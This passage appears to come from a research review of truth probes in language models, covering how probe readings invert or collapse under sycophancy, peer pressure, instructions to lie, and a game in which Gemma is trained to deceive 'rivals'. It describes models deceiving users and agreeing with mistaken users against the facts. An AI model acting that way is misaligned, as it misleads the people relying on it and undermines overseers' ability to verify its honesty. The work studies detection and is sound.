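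Probing earlier layers would be a fairer test, but a letter probe hardly works there. On neutral prompts without the fixed ending, Kumarappan and Mujoo's probes were 33% accurate at layer 9, 41% at layer 14 and 80% at layer 19. If a letter probe failed at layer 12 under pressure, we would learn little, because it would fail there without pressure too. Kumarappan and Mujoo report accuracy under pressure only for the final layer, so their results don't show whether the model still represents which option is true.

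Joswin and colleagues trained letter probes, both linear and small neural networks, on neutral medical questions. They then applied the probes without retraining, across the model's layers, to prompts in which a physician endorsed a wrong answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of both kinds of probe fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28 on questions where the model adopted the physician's answer. It stayed almost perfect on questions where the model did not. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

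Past the critical layer, the reading was right exactly when the model was right, so it is useless as a check on the verdict. Before the drop in accuracy, however, the correct letter was still readable in Gemma on questions that the model went on to answer incorrectly, so a verifier might succeed by reading slightly earlier. It would have to find that layer separately for each model and test it with physicians who are right as well as those who are wrong.

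Joswin and colleagues call the drop an erasure of the correct answer because nonlinear probes failed along with linear ones. But both kinds of probe were trained only on neutral activations, and even a nonlinear probe can miss information that is encoded differently than in its training data. Showing erasure would require training new probes on the pressured activations and finding that they also fail.

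One of the paper's own examples is evidence against erasure. Gemma was asked about the urine of a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin. It reasoned that bicarbonate would be low, whether or not it was given the physician's hint. With the hint, however, it then chose an option that listed bicarbonate as high. The model still had the relevant fact but failed to choose an answer that matched it.

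The shift also seems to differ from question to question. For each question, Joswin and colleagues added the difference between the hinted and neutral activations to the neutral run. This switched 63% to 82% of answers to the physician's choice, but adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7%. Subtracting one general "authority" direction therefore probably wouldn't correct the readings.

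Sun and colleagues applied linear probes to the tokens of the answer options instead of the last token. On questions absent from their training data, the probes could tell the correct option from the one that a persuasive passage promoted. They also trained a small correction to the attention heads that select between options. This correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points in four models and left at least 95% of the answers to neutral prompts unchanged. Since every passage promoted a wrong answer, both the probes and the correction could have learned to recognise the promoted option rather than the true one. Testing them with passages that argue for correct answers would distinguish between these two possibilities.

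### Factual truth probes on answers that follow the user

The main experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* use probes for truth rather than for letters. Ying and colleagues collected true and false claims of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They presented all but the ethical claims to Llama-3.3-70B as if they were the model's own replies to "Please tell me a fact." They then averaged the layer-33 activations over each reply and fitted a logistic regression. Probes fitted on one kind of claim transferred well to the others. A probe fitted on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

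For the sycophantic replies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU neutrally and recorded its answers. They then repeated each question after a short biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise and named an answer. If the model had originally chosen A, one half of a pair has the user prefer D and the model switch to D, while the other has the same user prefer A and the model stay with A. A truth probe should score the reply "A" above the reply "D".

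The factual probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than chance. Both the user and the model endorse the answer in each half of a pair, so endorsement cannot have hidden a truth signal. This makes the result stronger evidence against factual probes than an inverted reading from a test in which every user is wrong.

The data supports only limited conclusions because Ying and colleagues treated the model's original answer in each pair as the true one. They kept answers to which the model had given a probability above 0.5, and got similar results when they kept only correct answers.

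The model also switched its verdict on only 8.5% of the questions, and did so more often when it had been less confident. In some of these cases, it may have revised its view after hearing from an expert, and the probe's score may have followed that revision. If so, the probe tracks the model's current estimate better than the low AUROC suggests, but it is no better at verifying facts.

Finally, the training claims stated facts in full, whereas the sycophantic replies took the form "I believe the best answer is (D)". This change of format may explain part of the loss. Scoring neutral replies that gave correct and incorrect letters would have measured how much, but the comparison did not include any.

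### Truth under an instruction to be dishonest

Ying and colleagues also built what they call an expectation-inverted set, in which true and false statements come after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Only the false statements do what the user asked, so the researchers label the true ones as lies.

With these labels, a probe that still tracked literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether the model had followed the instruction would have an AUROC near 1. The one-sentence instruction brought the factual probes' AUROC to about 0.55, so they no longer tracked literal truth and did not track compliance either.

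A new probe fitted on the expectation-inverted set separated its two groups almost perfectly, so the information was still in the activations. On ordinary claims this probe had an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing its scores gives about 0.72, so the direction it found is related to literal truth outside the role-play.

### When two probes will agree

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. Activations in the 70B model have 8,192 numbers, but nearly all their variation lies along fewer than 100 to 200 directions. Two probes can have very different weights along the remaining directions and still give almost the same scores, because the activations hardly differ there. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by how the activations vary:

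cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each activation value varies and how the values vary together. They call this measure Mahalanobis cosine similarity.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are a = (1, 2) and b = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4) / 5, or −0.6, which suggests that their scores tend to move in opposite directions. Weighting the cosine by the variances gives (100 − 4) / (100 + 4), or 0.92, because the first number accounts for most of the variation in both scores and both probes give it the same weight.

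The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since aᵀΣb is the covariance of those scores and the terms under the root are their variances. If b is a probe fitted on the same kind of data as the test set, it ranks the test examples almost perfectly, and any probe whose scores correlate closely with b's must rank them well too. This explains why the measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

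The result also has limited practical use, because computing the similarity requires a probe fitted on labelled examples of the new framing, and a builder who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly. The measure is more useful for interpreting earlier disputes. Pandey and Genadi et al. both drew conclusions from ordinary cosines between sycophancy and truth directions, but a low ordinary cosine does not show that the corresponding probes would disagree.

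### Base models and later training

If training to please raters caused these failures, base models should be less prone to them. The evidence differs for verdicts and for readings. For verdicts, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four model families on questions that both versions answered confidently. The base version flipped at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Mistral-7B. When the wrong arguments appeared as the model's own earlier replies, Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 92% of questions as a base model and on 38% after instruction tuning. Learning to predict text is apparently enough to make a model follow a unanimous group, and later training often reduces this tendency.

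The truth signal was nevertheless easier to read in base models. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic replies. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the instruction-tuned versions. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when they put a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the difference depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

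Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may explain why instruction-tuned models are more sycophantic. Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison gives that idea little support, although peer arguments and an expert user's opinion are different kinds of pressure. Pandey's training experiment is also hard to reconcile with it, because agreement with mistaken users fell sharply while the transfer of the probe hardly changed. How often a model gives in seems largely separate from how well a factual probe reads it when it does. Switching to a base model would not solve the verifier's problem, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.74 still ranks about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

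### What framed training examples recover

A single probe can work across datasets despite poor transfer. When Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe fitted on a single dataset, including on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. They then repeatedly removed the probe's direction and fitted a new probe. The first direction alone classified at least 85% of examples correctly in every dataset, and the next four also worked across all of them.

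A direction that works everywhere may combine unrelated signals rather than correspond to one general notion of truth in the model. Suppose truth moves the activations of ordinary claims by (2, 0) and those of sycophantic replies by (0, 2). A probe along (1, 0) detects truth only in the ordinary claims, while a probe along (1, 1) detects it in both by adding the two signals. A third kind of framing could still move the activations along a direction that the second probe does not detect.

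*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found a similar pattern with probes that detect sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on sycophantic replies about facts had an AUROC of 0.61 on sycophantic replies about opinions, and the reverse transfer reached 0.70. A probe fitted on both kinds had an AUROC of 0.92 on each, even though their average directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.11. In Gemma-3-12B, the cosine was 0.84, and probes fitted on one kind transferred well to the other, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91.

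Steering experiments by Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general direction is a mixture. In the 8B Llama model, steering along most directions specific to one kind of data slightly increased the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers, while steering along the general direction slightly decreased it. They propose that general directions may be sums of specific ones, useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

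Their joint probe's training data counted true statements as lies whenever the user had asked for dishonesty, so the probe would need new labels for literal truth under every framing to serve as a fact verifier. With that change, the experiments support training on a mixture of neutral and framed claims. Training on neutral claims alone gave readings that inverted under peer pressure and fell close to chance when the model followed an expert, whereas adding labelled examples of the framing made it possible to find a direction that worked. Kumarappan and Mujoo did not refit their letter probes on pressured prompts, so the evidence for recovery comes from framings already included in the probe's training data.

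## What a probe measures when truth and answer disagree

A probe fitted on neutral claims may learn to predict the model's verdict instead of the truth, because the two are the same whenever the model answers correctly. The letter probes that reversed under peer pressure may have done this. Suppose someone trains a truth probe on neutral claims that the model gets right, then tests it on claims that come with a mistaken opinion from the user. The table assumes a model that always agrees with the user's opinion.

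| Claimed capital of Australia | User's opinion | Used for | Is the claim true? | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | None | Training | Yes | "True" |
| Sydney | None | Training | No | "False" |
| Canberra | "I believe this is false" | Testing | Yes | "False" |
| Sydney | "I believe this is true" | Testing | No | "True" |

In the training rows, the truth of the claim and the model's verdict always match, so labeling the activations by either one produces the same probe. Testing the probe on additional neutral claims that the model gets right cannot show whether it measures truth or the verdict. This aliasing resembles the problem with negation, where affirmative claims alone could not separate truth from a feature that reverses when a claim contains "not".

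In the test rows the two labels are opposites, so a probe that does well on one must do badly on the other. Let t be the score of a random true claim and f the score of a random false one. If ties count as half, the AUROC for truth is

P(t > f) + ½ P(t = f).

The model calls every true claim in the test false and every false claim true. The AUROC of the same scores for predicting the verdict is therefore

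P(f > t) + ½ P(t = f).

When every verdict is wrong, a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the verdict add up to 1. Each pair of a true and a false claim counts toward the truth AUROC if the true claim scores higher and toward the verdict AUROC if the false claim does, with ties split equally. For example, if the true claims score 1 and 3 and the false ones 2 and 4, the true claim scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the verdict. An AUROC of 0.02 for truth is therefore the same result as one of 0.98 for the verdict.

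The sum is 1 only if the model gets every test claim wrong. If the model disagrees with some users, the builder can compare the claims on which it agreed with the user to those on which it did not. A probe that tracks truth should rank both groups correctly, while one that tracks the verdict should fail only on the claims where the model agreed. Joswin and colleagues found the second pattern in the late layers.

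### A game with allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu studied aliasing with a simple game. The prompt states a fact, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new code for the reply, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so that a probe cannot recover the value just by predicting the next letter.

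Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. In all three training runs, the model learned to give rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, a probe fitted only on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the true value perfectly, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had lost or hidden it.

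Reversing the ally probe's scores would also have ranked the rival trials almost perfectly, but it would have ranked the ally trials backwards. The mixed probe was fitted to rank both correctly, which it could not have done from the model's answer and the speaker's role alone. The answer matches the true value when the speaker is an ally and is the opposite when the speaker is a rival, so no weighted sum of answer and role can separate trials with a true value of 1 from those with a true value of 0. The activations must therefore contain something more about the true value. However, Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials, so the published results do not confirm that one probe works for both roles.

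The ally probe failed only in the later layers of the 42-layer model. In one run, its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. In the other two runs, it had begun to fall by layer 24. These drops occurred close to layer 28, where answers become readable in the same model. Jayabahu cites similar findings by Mallen and colleagues, whose middle-layer probes usually gave the correct answer when a model answered untruthfully, while later-layer probes sometimes matched the model's output. Probing the middle layers may therefore avoid some of the problem, even if the training labels are aliased.

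Aliased labels do not always lead to a reversed reading. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the true value was, so they were wrong about half the time. Ally probes for these models still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. When Jayabahu changed the training settings, Llama learned to deceive rivals consistently, and its ally probe's AUROC was 0.056. The labels were aliased in both Llama runs, so aliasing alone cannot explain why only one probe reversed.

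The game differs from fact verification because its prompt contains the answer. The probe could read the value as early as layer 4, so it may have been reading a copy of the prompt. To verify a claim about Australia's capital, a model has to recall the fact.

Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the value, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it was reading the result of a computation. But in one run, the model deceived only 55% of rivals and answered only 73% of allies correctly. In this version, three attempts to train a model to deceive consistently failed. The contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 therefore holds only for facts stated in the prompt and answers one token long.

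The mixed probe was also trained on about 700 examples, including rival trials labelled with the true value, while the ally probe was trained on 350. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. Labelled examples of deception would be hard to get for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. Labelled examples with user opinions are much easier to get, since a builder can add a mistaken opinion to any claim whose truth value is known.

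### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers comparing framings must also decide whether to fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and fitted an ally probe on one of them. On rival trials from the other 14 versions, this frozen probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. Ally probes fitted separately for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000.

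For one version of the instruction, the frozen and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, however, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted probe had 0.080. The model and its activations were identical, so the difference came from the probes. A researcher who saw only the refitted probe's result could have concluded that this version reversed the model's internal truth value.

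The model's behaviour did not predict how well the refitted probes would perform. Two versions of the instruction each led the model to deceive roughly 80% of rivals, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

Freezing a probe removes this source of variation, but a frozen probe can fail when the activations change. Jayabahu applied mixed probes fitted on stated values to trials in which the model had to work out the value. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes fitted on those trials reached 1.000. A frozen probe shows whether an existing verifier would keep working under a new framing. Testing whether the truth is still readable requires fitting a new probe with truth labels on examples where the truth and the model's answer differ. Refitting only on cases where they agree brings the aliasing back.

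### When the model misjudges its own answer

A model can also be wrong without pressure from a user, in which case its verdict matches its own judgment but not the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether probes trained to detect correct answers track correctness or the model's own judgment.

Lu had four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer mathematics problems and questions about film actors, eight times each. For each question that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, Lu picked one answer of each kind and asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept a pair only if the model was confident about both answers, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, so the later question could not have affected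 them.

This gives four kinds of answer: correct and endorsed (A), correct but rejected (B), wrong but endorsed (C), and wrong and rejected (D). If a is the average activation for A, b for B and so on, a probe trained only on cases where correctness and judgment agree has the mixed direction

M = a − d.

Lu splits this into a direction for the model's judgment, J, and one for correctness, K:

J = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

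K = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)].

J averages the effect of endorsement over correct and wrong answers, and K averages the effect of correctness over endorsed and rejected ones. Adding J and K cancels b and c, so M = J + K. The mixed probe therefore responds to both correctness and judgment.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a correct answer moves the activations by (1, 0) and a wrong one by (−1, 0), while endorsement moves them by (2, 2) and rejection by (−2, −2). Then M is (6, 4) and K is (2, 0).

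| Answer | Activation | Score along M | Score along K | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, endorsed | (3, 2) | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| B: correct, rejected | (−1, −2) | −14 | −2 | 1 |
| C: wrong, endorsed | (1, 2) | 14 | 2 | −1 |
| D: wrong, rejected | (−3, −2) | −26 | −6 | −1 |

The mixed probe works well on A and D but ranks the wrong answer C above the correct answer B. The correctness direction makes the same mistake because endorsement changes the first number more than correctness does. A probe along (1, −1) is unaffected by endorsement and classifies all four answers correctly.

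Lu found this kind of mistake in real models. Lu took directions fitted on mathematics and tested them on films, and vice versa, using only answers of types B and C, where correctness and judgment conflict. Across the four models, the judgment direction predicted the model's judgment with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, below chance in all eight tests. The same pattern appeared when Lu tested both directions on MMLU and TruthfulQA without refitting them.

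An ordinary difference-of-means probe, fitted using only correctness labels, also tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed ranking was 0.57 to 0.87. A probe trained on accurate labels could therefore still mainly track the model's judgment.

The one exception occurred when the training and test problems were on the same subject. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correctness direction fitted on mathematics predicted correctness on new mathematics problems about as well as the judgment direction predicted judgment.

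Despite these results, correctness may still be readable when the model misjudges an answer. Lu compared differences between averages. To find a direction like (1, −1) in the example, one would train a classifier to get the conflicting cases right, and Lu did not do this. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also ranked answers better than the model did when asked directly whether they were true, which would have been hard for a probe that read only the model's judgment. Lu's sample also cannot show how common such conflicts are, because it contained only confident judgments on questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly.

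Tran (2026) suggests in *Not One Belief* that a probe fitted to detect correct answers may instead track whether the model keeps its answer. Tran fitted a probe on models' first answers to short factual questions and then froze it. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and it repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. If the probe tracked truth, its score should not have risen, because the answer was still wrong. But an extra turn of conversation could also raise scores generally without changing how they rank true and false answers. The result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support from Llama-3-8B, but did not hold for four other models.

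### Telling truth, judgment and verdict apart

When a model wrongly judges a claim to be true, a probe that follows the model's judgment will give that claim a high score, even if no user has expressed an opinion. The model's verdict will agree with the probe, so comparing the two won't reveal the error. Such a probe could still be useful against sycophancy on claims that the model judges correctly on its own. But the builder should describe the probe's output as the model's estimate rather than as the truth.

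The table shows what each kind of probe should do with a false claim, assuming the model's own judgment does not change when the user gives an opinion. The misconception is one the model believes.

| False claim | User's opinion | Verdict | Truth probe | Judgment probe | Verdict probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | None | "False" | Low | Low | Low |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | It is true | "True" | Low | Low | High |
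| A common misconception | None | "True" | Low | High | High |
| A common misconception | It is false | "False" | Low | High | Low |

All three probes give the same result in the first row, so even a perfect score on such claims does not show that a probe measures truth. The second row distinguishes a verdict probe from the other two, and the last two rows distinguish a truth probe from a judgment probe. Studies of sycophancy leave out claims that the model gets wrong even when the prompt contains no opinion, but a test of a fact verifier should include them because users will ask about them.

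If the opinion changes the model's judgment as well as its verdict, the judgment probe will give a high score in the second row too. A reversed reading there could therefore mean that the probe had been tracking the verdict, that the model had changed its estimate, or that the activations had shifted in a way the probe could not handle. None of these would prove that the truth could no longer be decoded from the activations. Even if newly fitted probes failed too, a different kind of probe, or one at another layer, might succeed.

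### Whether the reading is a belief

The title of Pandey's paper states that language models know they are wrong when they agree with a mistaken user. That is a stronger claim than that a probe can separate true claims from false ones. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling something in a model's activations a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means readings from the activations are mostly right about things the model should know. Coherence means the readings fit together logically and stay the same when a claim is reworded without changing its meaning. Uniformity means the same method of reading the activations works across subjects. Use means the model draws on the representation, as it would on a belief, when it produces its output.

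High accuracy doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because of the same ambiguity that causes aliasing. Test claims have to be settled facts, and most settled facts are also widely accepted and easy to check online, so a probe could track either of those properties instead. Negating the claims exposed this problem in Azaria and Mitchell's probes, whose accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

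Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a model assigns to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a representation of what most people believe could also be roughly coherent.

The requirements of coherence are less clear when a user states an opinion. The claim stays the same, which suggests that the probe's reading should too. But an opinion can be evidence, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model may update its beliefs during a conversation, though they leave open how stable those beliefs should be. A model could reasonably revise its estimate on an obscure medical question after hearing from a physician, but one user's unsupported opinion is a poor reason to change its estimate of which city is Australia's capital.

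Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four standards. In large models, they found strong accuracy and moderate coherence. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, and moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Results were particularly good for individual attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence, but proposes measuring how far models depart from it instead of abandoning the idea of belief.

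Other evidence on the use standard is less favourable. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Bürger and colleagues' truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, with the model instructed to answer falsely. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each feature matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

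Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing 16 random features changed it on 1%. Nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", and they did not make the answers more accurate. Moving activations along a whole probe direction can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the model barely uses much of what the probe reads.

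A verifier doesn't need the model to use its truth representation in every verdict. If the representation had determined the verdict when the user was mistaken, the verdict would have been correct and needed no fixing. People sometimes say things they don't believe, and a model's verdict could likewise differ from its belief. But if the representation is a belief, it should at least affect what the model does in other situations.

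Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on in a particular situation, whether or not one believes it. Like belief, acceptance can affect a model's output, extend across subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much of Herrmann and Levinstein's test. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede add that a model might have fragmented beliefs, with different contexts bringing out different ones.

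Both possibilities apply to sycophancy. A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia might accept this only for the sake of the conversation, or it might have one belief when asked neutrally and another when talking to that user. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein raise a related doubt about whether representations can count as beliefs if they do not guide behaviour consistently across prompts. Researchers can partly answer these objections by applying probes in many contexts, but they would also need to know how the model behaves in each.

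Smolin and Wilder (2026) study behaviour alone in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models cases such as a patient who might have kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Presenting the same decision as a bet or as a choice between costs changed what weaker models did but had little effect on the strongest.

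For the best models, asking directly for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. A direct question is therefore a serious alternative to a probe when the wording is neutral. But Smolin and Wilder did not include users' opinions, and a model can act consistently on a false belief.

Their approach could still help interpret a probe. Suppose a model agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while a probe gives the claim a low score. The researcher could then ask, in the same conversation, which city a visitor should go to if they want to see the national parliament. If the model answers "Canberra", that answer supports the probe's low score. If it answers "Sydney", it may have changed its estimate, or it may still be going along with the user.

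## How wording, context and conversation move the truth reading

A truth reading should sometimes change with the prompt. Suppose a model is unsure whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. A statement that the national parliament sits in Canberra should raise its estimate, but a statement about penguins should not change it. In symbols, P(H | Q), the probability of a claim H given a premise Q, should differ from P(H) if Q is relevant to H and equal P(H) if it is not.

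A user's bare opinion is a harder case, because people endorse true claims more often than false ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after someone endorses it are

odds before × P(endorsement | true) / P(endorsement | false).

Suppose users endorse true claims three times as often as false ones. If a model puts the probability that Sydney is Australia's capital at 0.1%, a user's endorsement should raise it only to about 0.3%. If the model puts an obscure claim at 50%, the same endorsement should raise it to 75%. A truth reading can therefore be right to move after a user gives an opinion, but a large move on a well-known fact is an error.

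Ma and colleagues tested whether models' answers reflect this difference. They call it unsupported yielding when a model drops a correct answer under pushback that contains no new information, and rational updating when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing evidence. On EX-FEVER, their four models corrected 80% to 87% of their wrong answers when the relevant passage came as "a reference note", but only 46% to 66% when the same passage followed "I think". Llama-3.1-8B corrected 56% of its wrong answers when the user supplied evidence, but abandoned nine in ten of its correct ones when the user merely named a wrong answer. The two rates come from different questions, and a named answer is easier to copy than a passage is to interpret, but the model's changes of answer still depended little on evidence.

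Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure cut its unsupported yielding on EX-FEVER by 33 points, but it also cut rational updating by 49 to 54 points. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same attention heads and MLP neurons drive both behaviours. Removing all of the user's influence from the activations might therefore also remove the effect of evidence.

### Premises that should and should not matter

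In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how premises change a truth probe's reading. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B. In one prompt, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. The probe then scores either the claim that "December" is the correct answer or the claim that "June" is.

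The premise effect is the probe's probability for the claim after the premise, minus its probability for the claim alone. One error score adds up the effects that go in the wrong direction, such as when a supporting premise lowers the probability. Four other error scores, E1 to E4, measure how much the probability moves when the premise is changed, divided by the premise effect. A score of 1 means the change moved the probability as much as the original premise did. In the invented example below, the probability is 0.5 for the claim alone and 0.8 after a supporting premise, so the premise effect is 0.3.

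| Score | Change to the premise | New reading | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random letters replace its words | 0.65 | No premise (0.5) | 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.50 |
| E2 | An unrelated statement replaces it | 0.44 | No premise (0.5) | 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.20 |
| E3 | The prompt calls it incorrect | 0.60 | No premise (0.5) | 0.10 / 0.3 = 0.33 |
| E4 | The prompt calls it incorrect | 0.60 | Premise called correct (0.8) | 0.20 / 0.3 = 0.67 |

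E1 and E2 should be close to 0. E3 and E4 reflect opposite expectations, so no model can score 0 on both. If the reading follows whatever the prompt asserts, E3 should be 0, since a supporting premise labeled incorrect in the prompt should no longer raise the reading. If the reading instead depends on whether the model itself represents the premise as true, the prompt's label should make no difference and E4 should be 0.

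In Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe fitted on science questions without premises still responded to evidence. Its average probability was 0.50 for claims alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. But its error ratios, E1 and E2, were 1.04 and 0.90, so a line of random letters typically moved a reading about as far as a relevant premise did. Fitting the probe on prompts with premises lowered the ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. These ratios may exaggerate the problem because they become very large when a premise hardly moves a claim's reading, although the researchers trimmed extreme values. Even so, irrelevant text can evidently shift a claim's score considerably.

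The results for premises labeled incorrect in the prompt are more relevant to users who mislead the model. The premises in the science questions are general facts, so labeling one incorrect asserts a falsehood. When supporting premises were labeled incorrect, the same probe's average reading was 0.59 instead of 0.78, a loss of about two thirds of the premise effect. A user who is wrong about one fact can therefore change the reading for another. In OLMo's later layers, the prompt's labels affected the instruction-tuned version more than the base version.

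Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe beat chance and also ignored the premises, so changing layers would not give a context-free reading. They also moved the activations of true premises in Llama-2-13B backwards along the truth direction, which lowered the probe's probability for claims that the premises supported by up to about ten percentage points. The model therefore seems to use its representation of one statement's truth when it represents the next, so an error in the first can affect the second.

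### How far context turns the truth direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, described the effect of context geometrically. They used four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and datasets that include real fact-checks paired with evidence. For each statement, they instructed the model to write one text supporting it and one refuting it, with and without the context. One text is true and the other false. The truth vector v is the activation just before the model starts the true text minus the activation just before it starts the false one.

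With v₀ for the vector without context and v₁ for the vector with it, the two measures are

cos θ = (v₀ · v₁) / (|v₀| |v₁|) and relative magnitude = |v₁|² / |v₀|².

The angle θ shows how far the context turns the vector, and a relative magnitude above 1 means that the context moves true and false further apart. Together they determine what happens to a frozen probe that points along v₀. The gap between its scores for true and false becomes

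(|v₁| / |v₀|) cos θ

times its original size. If θ is 60° and the relative magnitude is 1.34, the gap shrinks to √1.34 × 0.5, or 58% of what it was. At 90° the gap vanishes, and beyond 90° the reading inverts.

In all four models, θ was close to 90° in the early layers, fell sharply towards the middle, and then levelled off or rose again. It never reached zero in any model, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was lowest near layer 15. In Llama's last layer, the relative magnitude ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across eight datasets, so context usually widened the gap slightly as well as changing its direction.

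Adarsh and colleagues then replaced the relevant context with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages from other statements. The table shows how much further the relevant context turned the truth vector in Llama's last layer than the irrelevant text did. Negative numbers mean the irrelevant text turned it more.

| Relevant context | Extra turn compared with irrelevant text |
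|---|---|
| Passages that contradict what the model has learned | 13° to 22° |
| Evidence on political claims | 12° to 14° |
| Evidence on scientific claims | 3° to 7° |
| Passages that agree with what the model has learned | −10° to 2° |

For scientific claims, real evidence turned the vector only a few degrees more than gibberish did. In the two smallest models, relevant context mostly turned the vector no further than irrelevant text did, but it separated true from false more widely. Much of the rotation apparently comes from adding any text at all. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that even a nonsense phrase or an instruction to judge correctness turns the truth direction.

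Adarsh and colleagues suggest that an unusually large angle in the later layers could warn of a conflict between a document and the model's knowledge. It would not show which of the two is right. The angle also correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False".

A more basic limitation is that neither measure depends on which text is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" reverses both v₀ and v₁, so the angle between them and the ratio of their lengths stay the same. Strictly, the experiment measures how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. A probe fitted on plain claims may follow a different direction, which context may rotate by a different amount.

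### Unusual wording

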